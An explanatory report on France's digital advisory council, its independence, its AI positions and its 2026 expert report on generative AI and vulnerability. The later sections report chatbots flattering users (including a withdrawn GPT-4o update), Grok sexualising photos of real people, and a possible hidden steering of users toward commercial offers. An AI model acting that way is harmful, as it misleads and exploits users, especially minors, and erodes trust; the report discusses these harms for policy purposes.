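# France's Conseil national du numérique (since 2025 the AI and Digital Council) and its positions on AI

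## What is the council, who sits on it and how independent is it?

The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum, in English the AI and Digital Council) advises the French government on digital technology and AI. From 2011 until September 2025 it was called the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), and most journalism and research about it uses that name. It publishes reports and opinions (*avis*), which ministers may follow or ignore. It cannot make rules, fine companies or block a law.

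### From an industry panel to an AI council

The first council represented the digital industry. Éric Besson, then the minister for industry, asked the entrepreneur Pierre Kosciusko-Morizet to propose a design for the council, and received his *Rapport relatif à la création du Conseil national du numérique* (2011) in February of that year. The decree creating the council followed on 29 April. The president appointed 18 members for two years, all from the industry: equipment makers, network operators, software publishers, online shops and social networks. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 110441*, the Socialist MP Marie-Françoise Pérol-Dumont objected that the government had left out consumers and elected officials against Kosciusko-Morizet's advice, and that a panel of companies invited conflicts of interest. The government replied eight months later that the council was mainly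 meant to promote the sector, and that consumer and family associations had their own forums.

*Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (2012), issued by François Hollande's government, widened the council's remit from the digital economy to the effects of digital technology on society as a whole. It raised membership to thirty, with equal numbers of women and men serving three-year terms. It also required the council to put its draft work programme online for a month of public comment.

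The decree of 8 December 2017 is still the legal basis. It split the thirty seats equally among business, research and people who work on the spread of digital technology or are affected by it, and it gave the council a role in preparing France's positions in Europe and abroad. Terms went back to two years. A law of August 2018 then added two deputies and two senators, according to CNNum's *Rapport d’activité du Conseil national du numérique 2018* (2019).

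The decree of 4 September 2025 amended the 2017 text, adding AI to the council's name and remit and allowing the co-chairs to bring in outsiders for particular pieces of work. The council is now half the size it was in 2018.

### How it works now

The council has two co-chairs and 15 members, according to CIANum's *The AI and Digital Council*. Three members come from other advisory bodies: the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (which represents unions, employers and associations), the Council of Economic Analysis, and the national digital ethics committee. The prime minister had only recently named the ethics committee's twenty members, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). Eight more council members are experts from companies, universities, public bodies or civil society, and the last four are members of parliament,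 two from each chamber. Nobody on the council receives a salary for the work, and the two-year terms can be renewed once.

The prime minister or the minister for AI and digital affairs, alone or with colleagues, can send the council a referral (*saisine*), a formal request to study a question. A majority of members can also decide to take up a question themselves. The government may consult the council on any draft law or regulation in its field, but does not have to. Consultation was already optional under the 2012 decree, when the MP Lionel Tardy cited several recent bills in questioning how the government was using this option, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 44981*.

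On its English page, CIANum describes itself as independent and, in the same sentence, "under the authority of the Minister Delegate". Its *Note d'intention* uses a looser French phrase, *placée auprès de*, roughly "attached to". In practice, its ties to the government are clear. The prime minister appoints the co-chairs and the experts. The permanent staff, who help write the reports, work in the Directorate General for Enterprises, the part of the economy ministry responsible for industrial policy. The staff has always been small. CNNum's *Bilan de mandature 2018* reports 11 people in the secretariat in October 2020 and an operating budget of €106,798.

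Against this stand the internal rules. CIANum's *Charte de fonctionnement et d’engagement* requires every member to publish a declaration of interests, including shares in digital companies, and to sit in a personal capacity unless they represent an institution. The full council approves work by "consensus", which here means the agreement of a majority, a real attempt at compromise with the rest, and a note of the remaining disagreements where there are any. Anyone who wants to speak in the council's name needs the co-chairs' consent. (The published version still has a placeholder where the date of adoption should be.)

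In some respects the older rules gave members more protection. Under CNNum's *Règlement intérieur et charte éthique du Conseil national du numérique* (2018), five dissenters could ask to publish a counter-decision beside the official one, though the chair's bureau had to agree. The council could also turn down a government referral if it lacked the means to answer it. The present charter contains neither clause. The full council met monthly in 2018. The charter now requires one full meeting a year, while the council's website gives the number as three.

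### The people

Co-chair Anne Bouverot was President Macron's special envoy for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. She had earlier run the GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, and co-chaired the commission on AI that the government set up in 2023. Her co-chair, Guillaume Poupard, directed ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, from 2014 to 2022 and then moved to Docaposte, the digital arm of the French post office. Both have worked for the state, which helps the council get heard in government but does little to reassure anyone who wants it to be independent of ministers.

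Three of the members listed in CIANum's *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique* work directly on AI or its effects. François Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and designed the ARC tests, which measure whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He also co-founded an AI laboratory, Ndea, which is the kind of interest the declaration of interests is meant to disclose. Serena Villata studies how machines can analyse and produce arguments. She was deputy scientific director of an AI institute in Nice when she joined, according to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata appointed member of the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). Antonin Bergeaud, an economist who was at HEC Paris when he joined, works on innovation and productivity. The parliamentary seats went to the deputies Paul Midy and Virginie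 Duby-Müller and the senators Patrick Chaize and Colombe Brossel.

The entrepreneur Gilles Babinet became the first chair in 2011. Benoît Thieulin led the council during its large consultation of 2014–2015. Mounir Mahjoubi took over in February 2016 and left within a year to join Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. Marie Ekeland, a start-up investor, chaired the council for about a week in December 2017. Salwa Toko, who had founded an association that brings girls into computing, was chair from 2018 to 2020. Babinet returned in 2021 as co-chair with the banker Françoise Mercadal-Delasalle.

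### Three tests of independence

The clearest early example of the council's influence comes from a time when it and the government agreed. In September 2014 Prime Minister Manuel Valls asked the council to run a national consultation on digital policy. Over five months it collected 17,678 contributions from around 5,000 participants, on an open online platform and at events in four cities outside Paris. The members turned them into 70 recommendations in a report called *Ambition numérique*. Valls received it on 18 June 2015 and announced his digital strategy at the same ceremony. That autumn the government put its draft bill online for citizens to amend and consulted the council again. The result was the Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016. The path from consultation to law is unusually short and easy to follow, but Valls had ordered the consultation because he wanted a law, so the case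 is weaker evidence of the council's influence when ministers don't want its advice.

In December 2017 a dispute broke out over who could sit on the council. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Marie Ekeland became chair on 11 December, with a new college of thirty members. CNNum's *Penser demain* (2017), a presentation of the new members, lists ten from civil society, including the essayist and film-maker Rokhaya Diallo, for "inclusion, rights", and the rapper Axiom, for "culture, inequalities". Diallo had called France institutionally racist and had defended the Islamic veil. Politicians on the right, and some on the left, attacked both appointments, and within days the government asked for Diallo's removal. Mediapart reported that the government's stated aim was to let the council work more "calmly". Mahjoubi, the minister who had to defend the decision, was a former chair of the council.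 He told a newspaper that after the appointment everyone had forgotten what the council was for.

Ekeland resigned on 19 December. According to Lee (2017), in *Black journalist's sacking sparks race row in France*, all but four members had gone by the next day. In the end, 28 of the other 29 left with her. Ekeland wrote in her letter that the way the government appointed and ran the council caused confusion and could not guarantee its independence. The seats stayed empty until the end of May 2018, when the government filled them under the same decree, so her criticism still held. The members' later rules on dissent and refusals protected what they might write but did not affect who was appointed.

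The new college was less docile than this beginning suggested. It first opposed the government over delivery riders and drivers who work through apps. A transport bill, the *loi d'orientation des mobilités*, would let platforms draw up a charter of social commitments to their self-employed workers in return for protection from claims that these workers were really employees. Toko argued in *Le Monde* in April 2019 that France risked a three-speed society of employees, the self-employed and a hybrid class in between. In September CNNum published an open letter calling on parliament to drop the charters.

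Parliament kept the charters. Opposition deputies and senators then challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews statutes, which struck down part of the scheme on 20 December 2019. The Sénat's *Décision n° 2019-794 DC du 20 décembre 2019* (2019) gives the ground as "negative incompetence", meaning that the legislature had left to others something that the constitution requires the law itself to settle. The charters survived, but without the presumption that the workers were not employees. Loiseau's *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2020) describes that presumption as both the bait and the reward for platforms. The ruling favoured the digital council's side, though the council had different reasons for its position.

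The overlap was closer on online hate speech. A bill by Laetitia Avia, an MP of the governing party, would have made large platforms remove "manifestly" hateful content within 24 hours. From March 2019 the council's members objected that the bill gave a judge's work to private companies, and that companies facing a deadline and a penalty would delete lawful posts to be safe. They signed open letters with the bar council, the Human Rights League and others. They proposed more money for the courts, faster procedures and better teaching about life online.

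On 18 June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down the removal duties. For posts that users had reported, it reasoned that platforms would have an incentive to take down anything disputed, lawful or not. For terrorist and child-abuse material, where the administration alone would have decided what was illegal, it found that the deadline left no time for a judge to rule. CNNum's members had made nearly the same arguments, according to CNNum's review of its own term. Many other organisations had made them too. The episode is good evidence that a council of government appointees could oppose the government in public and get the law right. It doesn't show that ministers listened, because in both cases a court stopped them.

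### The 2025 relaunch

The ministry announced the new name and co-chairs on 12 June 2025, during the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. The trade site FrenchWeb headlined its article "CNNum, buried alive, exhumed at VivaTech", according to the news aggregator Ground News (2025). The list of members followed in July. It appeared online on the morning of the presentation and then disappeared without explanation, according to the regional paper *Le Dauphiné libéré*, which Ground News' *Politics. the Composition of the Council of Artificial and Digital Intelligence* summarises. Clara Chappaz was the minister then. By January 2026 Anne Le Hénanff had succeeded her, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2026) records MPs questioning her.

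The official reason for the change is short. In its statement of intent for 2025–2027, CIANum explains the new name by the need to take in the AI revolution fully, at a time when democracy is fragile. It sets itself three aims:

- to analyse how digital technology and AI change the economy and society, with special attention to jobs and to Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers;
- to answer public worries about education, the attention economy, reliable information and copyright, with the protection of children online as a particular priority;
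- to argue for digital technology that is inclusive and environmentally sustainable.

The members also promise to take full part in the discussions on democracy that the president has begun. This is reasonable for advisers, but it also shows that the president sets much of the agenda.

France no longer legislates alone on most of these subjects, and two European regulations bear on nearly everything the council now proposes. One of them, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the requirements for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European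 Commission proposed delaying them, for some products until August 2028.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms of all kinds since February 2024 and covers much of what the hate bill tried to regulate. Platforms must deal with reports of illegal content and explain removals to users. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services and undergo outside audits. The Commission can fine these larger platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

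### What the public asked for

Before settling its programme for 2026, the council asked the public what it should work on. The online consultation ran from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 and drew 6,122 participants. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the government's office for administrative reform, analysed the answers in *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026). The office compared replies to the closed questions by sex, age and occupation. It used the state's own AI assistant to identify recurring themes in the open answers, and people then checked the assistant's wording and sorting.

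Participants could choose three economic and three social topics as priorities for the council:

| Economic topics | Share | Social topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on non-European companies | 61% | Reliability and quality of information | 64% |
| Changes in work and the job market | 54% | Environmental impact | 45% |
| Users' rights and competition | 45% | Changes in education | 39% |
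| Digital commons | 37% | Civil liberties | 37% |
| Competitiveness of French and European firms | 34% | Protection of minors online | 30% |
| Adoption of the technology by companies | 32% | Digital inclusion | 25% |
| | | Mental health of vulnerable groups | 19% |
| | | Discrimination by algorithms | 19% |

These are the priorities of people who chose to fill in a form about AI policy, and they are not a representative sample. Managers and professionals (*cadres*) made up 45% of participants and manual workers 0.4%, while each group is roughly a fifth of the French workforce. Men outnumbered women by 57% to 42%. A more representative sample might well have reversed the order of the first two economic topics, because *cadres* cared more about dependence on foreign companies, while employees and young people cared more about jobs. The summary reports that three in four participants see digital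 technology and AI as a danger to democracy, but the two relevant answers, "the main threat" (31%) and "a threat, but others are greater" (53%), add up to 84%.

In the free comments, some participants questioned the council's legitimacy, suspected a bias towards industry and wondered whether it could influence public decisions. When asked how the council could be open about its work, 57% of respondents wanted accounts of its proceedings that the general public could follow, and 46% wanted citizens chosen by lot in its working groups. The public's priorities also differed from the council's. Protection of minors, which the members had singled out in their statement of intent, came fifth of the eight social topics.

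## What did the council say about AI before its 2025 relaunch?

The council did its first substantial work on AI in early 2017. That January, François Hollande's government launched France IA, an initiative in which experts drafted a national AI strategy, and two junior ministers asked the council to study AI's economic and social effects. The council worked with France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister. The government received the study on 21 March (CNNum, 2017).

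### Jobs and tasks

*Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Hindi, Janin et al., 2017) argued that AI would transform many more jobs than it abolished. Rand Hindi led the working group for the council and Lionel Janin for France Stratégie, and three of the four rapporteurs were council staff. In a notice with the same title, France Stratégie (2017) presented the conclusions as the view of both institutions. But there is no sign that the council's members voted on the report or issued it as an opinion.

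The argument rests on the difference between a job and its tasks. The studies the group reviewed estimated that around 10% of jobs could be automated, but suggested that close to half of all tasks could change. A person may still do a job that a machine could do, because the outcome also depends on cost and on how firms and society choose to organise work. New jobs elsewhere in the economy would make up for some of the losses, as cheaper production increased exports, lower prices left households more to spend and new products opened new markets. The group's example was Germany, which used many robots and still employed more people in industry than France.

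The group proposed five questions for deciding which tasks should go to machines: whether the technology is good enough, whether the task calls for narrow or broad thinking, whether society would accept the change, whether the task needs emotional intelligence, and whether it needs difficult manual work. The group also warned about workers merely carrying out a machine's instructions and losing their skills, and wanted people always to be able to take back control.

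Its best evidence that people and machines work well together came from a 2016 contest in detecting cancer metastases. The software alone was wrong 7.5% of the time and the human alone 3.5%, but a human using the software was wrong only 0.5% of the time. This was one contest on one narrow task, and the ranking depended on how good the software was that year. The group also assumed that AI would stay narrow for a long time, but today's chatbots handle many kinds of task, so a worker who loses some tasks to them may have fewer others to move to.

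The group thought most of the value of AI lay in data, because Google, Facebook and others were publishing their algorithms and a mediocre algorithm with better training could beat a good one. It concluded that French companies and public bodies should find out what data they held and, where it made sense, pool it under their own control. Three of its seven recommendations are about data. The group also saw that only a few firms had enough computing power to sell AI as a service, and feared that these firms would become unavoidable middlemen, as Booking and Uber had. None of its recommendations deals with computing power.

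A legal subgroup saw no pressing need for new laws. Its members agreed that existing liability rules and contracts were good enough and that Europe should let the technology mature before legislating. The European Commission proposed the AI Act four years later.

The council sounded more worried in a short paper on eight subjects, written soon afterwards, following Emmanuel Macron's election in May 2017. CNNum called the consequences for employment "major and imminent" and proposed a broad inquiry into whether France's democratic and social model still worked when algorithms made decisions. The paper contains no new evidence on jobs, and it repeatedly offers further work, which suggests that the council was also pitching to the incoming government. It appeared in the council's own name, so it is closer to an official position than the March study, but it is a list of subjects and proposals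 rather than a formal opinion.

Its most concrete passage covers the fairness (*loyauté*) of online platforms, roughly whether they treat users and business customers honestly. After a referral in December 2016, the council was working on a method for checking this and on a public evaluation with an open network of contributors. It suggested using the work to prepare the European agency for digital trust that Macron had promised in his campaign. The EU later gave the job of supervising the largest platforms to the European Commission instead, under the Digital Services Act.

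### The Villani report

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to propose a French and European strategy for AI. Six people made up the mission with him, according to the report by Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues. Four came from the council: its secretary-general, Yann Bonnet, and the three rapporteurs for the March study, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin.

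The council never approved the result, and could hardly have done so, because its members had resigned en masse in December 2017, halfway through the mission, and their seats were still empty when the mission ended on 8 March 2018. The council therefore influenced France's first AI strategy through its staff.

Several proposals continue their earlier work. The March study had examined how people and machines could complement each other, and Villani's team now proposed an index with which companies could measure this, as well as a public laboratory on changes in work. The team also developed the earlier recommendations on data into plans to encourage companies to pool their data and to open some privately held data case by case. Its proposal that citizens should evaluate AI systems, alongside professional audits, closely resembles the earlier idea of evaluating platforms with outside contributors.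 The team went further on the law than the legal subgroup had, calling for assessments of discriminatory effects, group actions that worked in practice and new legislation on working conditions under automation.

Macron presented his AI strategy at the end of March 2018. The report's proposals on research, which the council had said little about, are the easiest to trace into policy. The state set up a network of interdisciplinary institutes and bought a supercomputer for researchers called Jean Zay.

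The mission's call for a body on AI ethics also led to a pilot committee on digital ethics. The committee started work in December 2019 under the national bioethics committee and produced nine opinions, on subjects from facial recognition to chatbots, according to CCNE (2024). The government made it permanent in 2024. The DSA later introduced compulsory audits.

### Generative AI and the AI Act

In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the minister for digital affairs asked the pilot ethics committee, not the council, for advice on the ethics of generative AI (CNPEN, 2023). The council does not seem to have issued a formal opinion on the AI Act either. Its co-chair Gilles Babinet was its best-known participant in the debate over the Act, but he spoke for himself.

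In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for strict rules on foundation models, large models that companies can adapt to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* that more than 150 executives had protested in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the Parliament's version regulated these models heavily regardless of how people used them. They argued that compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe.

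The signatories accepted a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety tests before release, and wrote that these requirements "must be enforced". They objected to putting the details into law while people knew so little about the risks. They wanted the law to state broad principles, and a European body of experts to apply and adapt them in dialogue with business. But a regulator with only broad principles to rely on may struggle to make a company run an expensive test or hold back a product.

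Babinet signed the letter as "Co-Chairman" of the Conseil national du numérique, but nothing indicates that the council adopted it. The other co-chair, Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, is not listed as a signatory. The other signatories included the three founders of Mistral AI, a French company that had a direct interest because it builds foundation models. Anne Bouverot, who took over the council two years later, signed as chairwoman of two companies.

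The French government moved in a similar direction that autumn. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes how the final negotiations stalled on 10 November, with France, Germany and Italy opposing binding rules for foundation models and preferring codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 still put duties on all makers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on makers of models that could pose a "systemic risk". It also created the European supervisor proposed in the letter, the AI Office, but made it part of the Commission and gave it detailed rules to enforce.

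Babinet was still unhappy the following March, after the deal on the Act was done, when he spoke at the city of Paris's hearing on AI. In the record, Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), he gives his personal view, calling himself "rather reserved" about the Act and its classification of models by numbers of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) "rather absurd". He had the unit wrong, as the Act presumes a systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. If his point was that size is a poor measure of danger, it holds for either unit.

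### The AI Commission of 2024

A week before the hearing, the government's AI Commission had given its report to President Macron. Babinet was a member of the commission, and Bouverot was one of its chairs. The first of the report's 25 recommendations was a national public debate on AI, which Babinet described as "carried" by the council. This is the clearest link between the two bodies. The commission is responsible for the other 24 recommendations.

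Much of the rest was about money and administration. Babinet listed a fund of €10 billion in the short term and €25 billion in the medium term, more spending on research, and a central authority to bring together data scattered across ministries. For the long term, he wanted pension funds to finance technology because the four countries that invest most in the digital economy all have them. He estimated that the United States invested four times as much per person as France and about twenty times as much in total. He said some colleagues had hesitated over pension funds for fear of looking like "nasty liberals", and that he had fought to keep the idea in.

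Critics have accused the commission of playing down serious risks, and Babinet's summary partly supports them. He mentioned that prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wanted a moratorium. He called himself an optimist and treated the dispute as a question of epistemology that nobody could yet settle. He thought governments should meanwhile start to regulate the technology and help people understand it. None of the measures he presented as the main ones addressed the dangers behind the calls for a moratorium.

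### Café IA

The council's recommendation of a public debate grew out of its own experience. It had organised about a hundred debates on digital technology around the country, and Babinet had held three more or less improvised ones in villages in the Drôme and the Vaucluse during his summer holiday in 2023. He found that people were afraid of losing their jobs and their autonomy, of an Orwellian administration and of damage to the environment. He considered these fears largely fantasy and reported that people thanked him after he explained how the technology worked. This is weak evidence, since people who attend a debate and thank the speaker are unlikely to be typical.

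From this the council developed Café IA, which it started in 2024. The word "café" stands for going where people already are. Local groups run the meetings, for example pensioners' associations, teachers or professional bodies, because they know their audience. The council offered them a catalogue of ready-made sessions and help in adapting these, and could arrange for an expert to travel to them. The hope was that groups would then carry on alone. (The hundred debates came before Café IA, so they are not a count of its events.)

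Babinet's model was Finland, where by his figures 4% of the population had taken a free online AI course. A French course he had helped start had reached about 0.5%.

The programme's materials are less one-sided than his remarks on fear. In a module on work, Café IA (2025) presents several forecasts. In 2014 the consultancy Roland Berger estimated that automation threatened 42% of French jobs within twenty years. Three years later the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an employment advisory body, put the figure at 10%, but thought that half of all jobs could be more than 50% automated. The OECD's 2018 estimates ranged from 4% to 40% depending on the country. Together, the forecasts show participants how much the results depend on the method, as the 2017 study also did. These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, and the council does not seem to have published its own study on chatbots and work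 in 2023.

Babinet gave the Paris councillors his personal view that the purpose of the public service was to serve the public, and that employment in it was a "secondary variable". He preferred the Scandinavian approach, in which people leave one job, receive support and retraining, and start another. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 study, in which the council's stated aim was to preserve and increase the value of human work.

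He also wanted ordinary citizens not only to understand AI but to help govern public algorithms, and perhaps design them, in "a sort of Swiss army". He argued that this was needed because the state would adopt AI widely for the productivity it needed, and opaque systems had already turned people against the administration. His example was Taiwan. Marek Kurek, who sat on a city panel of European residents, replied that Taiwan used iris recognition at its borders and bought personal data. Kurek was surprised that the council took so little account of the human side.

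### The Paris summit

Workers and citizens had more of a say at the council's main event for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, the council and the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) held a morning of debates on the place of citizens in the development of AI, according to CESE's announcement, *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025). In CNNum's published transcript, also titled *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the organisers say they wanted to widen the summit so that citizens' voices would be heard. The minister, Clara Chappaz, gave one of the opening speeches.

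One debate was about AI in public services. Associations described how automated decisions affect people who claim benefits, and transparency campaigners asked the state to disclose which algorithms it uses. The other was about work. A tax officials' union, a researcher on warehouses and an association of translators described employers who had introduced automated systems without consulting staff, and the loss of meaning and security that followed. The speakers' fears were about systems already in use. A lawyer from the data protection authority pointed out that the law already protects workers in such cases.

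The two councils concluded that the "citizen path" was the only one that could make AI more responsible. This is a joint position in the council's name, but again not a formal opinion. The claim is too strong for a morning of testimony to support, since the speaker from the data protection authority had just described another path, the law.

The council also partnered with the platform Make.org, two universities and the think tank The Future Society on an online consultation for the summit. More than 11,000 people took part. According to the organisers, citizens and experts agreed on most points. Participants were fairly open to AI in public services, even for medical diagnosis, but most wanted it to inform human decisions rather than replace them.

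There is little sign that the council influenced the outcome. About sixty countries, not including the United States and Britain, signed a final declaration calling for inclusive AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Inclusion and the effects on work both came up on 7 February, but they were already on the summit's official agenda, and three days left little time to change a text that governments had been negotiating.

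Café IA continued after the summit and after its founders' time in office. ANCT, the state's agency for local development, invited the advisers who help people with digital tools to take part. In April 2025 the council published a report on these advisers and the spread of the cafés. At the relaunch that June, the government tasked Babinet with taking the programme nationwide, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*.

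## How does it want to protect people from generative AI, and use it in schools?

The council's fullest answer came on 10 November 2026, when nine experts it had brought together gave President Macron a 177-page report, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protect without preventing"). According to the report, the minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had asked the council on 20 February to set up a commission on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities, with special attention to minors. Her letter asked for conclusions in May, so the experts were six months late, as Bada (2026) points out in *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen*.

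Serena Villata, the council member who studies computational argumentation, led the group with two professors of psychiatry, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard. The other six were a neuropsychologist, two law professors, an economist, the co-director of the digital inclusion charity Emmaüs Connect, and Marc Faddoul, co-founder of AI Forensics, which investigates platforms' algorithms. None of the nine came from an AI company, but companies took part in the 55 hearings, along with doctors, researchers, regulators and child-protection groups. CIANum also credits five of its own staff, including its director. There is no sign that the full council voted on the 18 recommendations, so they are best read as the experts' own.

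### Thinking, attachment and abuse

The concern starts with individual users, who let chatbots think, write and decide for them. Gaillard worries that people do not acquire the skills they delegate, as he told AFP in Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). He thinks this applies to everyone, but the experts consider minors more exposed because their brains are still developing. They call the accumulated loss a "cognitive debt".

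To support this, the council's web page cites MIT researchers for the claim that writing with chatbots reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, and the phrase "cognitive debt" comes from its subtitle. The researchers had 54 people in the Boston area write short essays, twenty minutes at a time. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers recorded the writers' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and used the recordings to estimate how strongly different regions influenced one another. This connectivity was up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group than in the group without tools.

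The council's wording does not describe the study fairly. A reader would take "cognitive amplitude" to mean the power to think, which the experiment did not measure. The council also left out the words "up to". Weaker connectivity while a machine does part of the work may only mean that the person is doing less of it. Two other results are more worrying. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. And when some ChatGPT users later had to write without it, their connectivity was still comparatively low. That would be evidence of a debt, but only 18 people came back for this session, and only half of them had been using ChatGPT. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe the findings as harm or damage to the brain.

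The second risk is emotional dependence, which the experts trace to chatbots' human-like design and their sycophancy. Chatbots can become sycophantic without anyone planning it, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

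Gaillard goes further and describes a system with "no other intention than to keep you online". This description fits a service funded by advertising better than one that sells subscriptions, where a customer who chats all day for a flat fee costs the company money. The council's page also says that 92% of adolescents report spending more time than they want on these tools. According to Technomedia's *Intelligence artificielle : un rapport préconise des tests indépendants avant le lancement* (2026), the figure comes from a survey by Interface and YouGov and is the share of French adolescents already using generative AI who said this about at least one of the tools in the survey. That is still a lot of teenagers, but wanting to spend less time on an app doesn't show emotional dependence on it.

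On sexual abuse the experts have a strong case, but some of their figures are doubtful. Their best example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early January 2026 users could ask it to sexualise a photo of a real person, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. *Nos vulnérabilités face à l’IA générative* (2026), published by the machine-written news site Le Fil IA, gives two more of the experts' figures. The first is that the equivalent of one pupil per class reported being a victim of sexual deepfakes in 2025. UNICEF used almost the same comparison in February 2026 for the worst-affected of eleven countries it had studied, so the figure probably does not describe French classrooms. The second is that the American clearing house for child-abuse reports received 500,000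 reports of AI-generated material, a rise of 10,538% in two years, which implies a starting point of only about 4,700. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images, not AI-generated ones, in data it was collecting to train its models.

On the risks to society, the experts argue that models repeat stereotypes and can reduce differences between cultures and languages, and that people increasingly get their news and political information from these models. In a Terra Nova–Harris Interactive poll, 16% of French people said they had used generative AI to help them choose in the 2026 municipal elections. The British think tank Demos asked five AI tools about the Scottish elections and found factual errors in 109 of 320 answers, about a third. These findings are reasonable grounds for concern, though neither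 shows that a wrong answer changed anyone's vote.

The council's page also states that 73% of French people use generative AI to get information. This is hard to reconcile with the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), which puts the number of users at 33 million, just under half the population. Perhaps the 73% includes people who read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

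The experts' last argument concerns what they call the "economy of cognition". Social networks make money from attention, but a chatbot company learns much more about its users, because they tell it how they reason and what they are about to decide. It can infer from this that someone is short of money or psychologically fragile, and place a commercial offer inside what looks like advice. The experts present this as a possibility, because the companies are still working out how to make money. This argument is their most original, and it doesn't depend on any of the disputed figures about brains.

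### A licence before sale

The most demanding recommendation would require companies to show that a consumer chatbot protects its users well enough before they may sell it in Europe. According to Technomedia, the experts want to extend the prior assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems to these products. Specialists from several disciplines would assess each product with the regulators and check it again after launch, particularly after each major change. A company that fell short could have to withdraw its product. The assessment would also cover assistants inside social networks but, according to Bada, not professional tools. Benyamina compares the scheme to the marketing authorisation that a medicine needs.

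An episode from April 2025 supports the idea. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything. The company admitted that some of its own testers had felt something was off, but that it had released the update anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. An outside assessor would have had less reason to overrule the testers. The case also shows why a single test at launch would not be enough, since the update came more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

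The comparison with medicine is less helpful for working out what the assessors would test. A medicine has a fixed composition and treats a named condition, whereas a chatbot changes every few weeks and people use it for almost anything. An assessor can check some risks in an afternoon, such as whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, or whether it will undress someone in a photo. Dependence takes much longer to assess. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were also lonelier and more dependent on it. But they could not tell how far heavy use had caused the loneliness, because participants chose how much to chat. Repeating such a trial for every major version would greatly slow releases, but a rule that skipped it would leave out one of the harms that worry the experts most.

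Companies can object that this is expensive and would hurt small European firms most, since OpenAI and Google can afford specialist teams. The experts anticipated this objection and, Bada reports, said they did not want to hold back the French or European economy. A better reply is that even the executives who protested against the draft AI Act in 2023, including Mistral's founders, accepted safety tests before release. The disagreement is therefore more about who sets the standard for passing than about whether to test.

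The exemption for professional tools fits poorly with the diagnosis. An employee who lets a chatbot do her thinking loses practice just as a student does, and the same model often runs both consumer and office products. The exemption does make the scheme smaller and easier to run, which may justify it. Open models are a harder gap to close, because anyone can download them and run them at home. An assessor can keep a company's app off the market but can do little about a model that is already on thousands of computers.

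### Could France do it alone?

France almost certainly could not introduce a licence for chatbots in this form. The AI Act is a single-market law, and one of its purposes, according to its first recital, is to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. A French licence would be such a restriction. The EU treaties let a country add stricter rules after harmonisation, but only on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and for a problem specific to that country, so concern about teenagers confiding in chatbots would not qualify.

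The European Commission could not easily do it alone either. It can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the Act already names, such as employment, education and law enforcement. General conversation is not one of them, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. They would also have to change the assessment procedure. For most uses on the list, companies assess their own systems, so under the present procedure OpenAI would assess ChatGPT.

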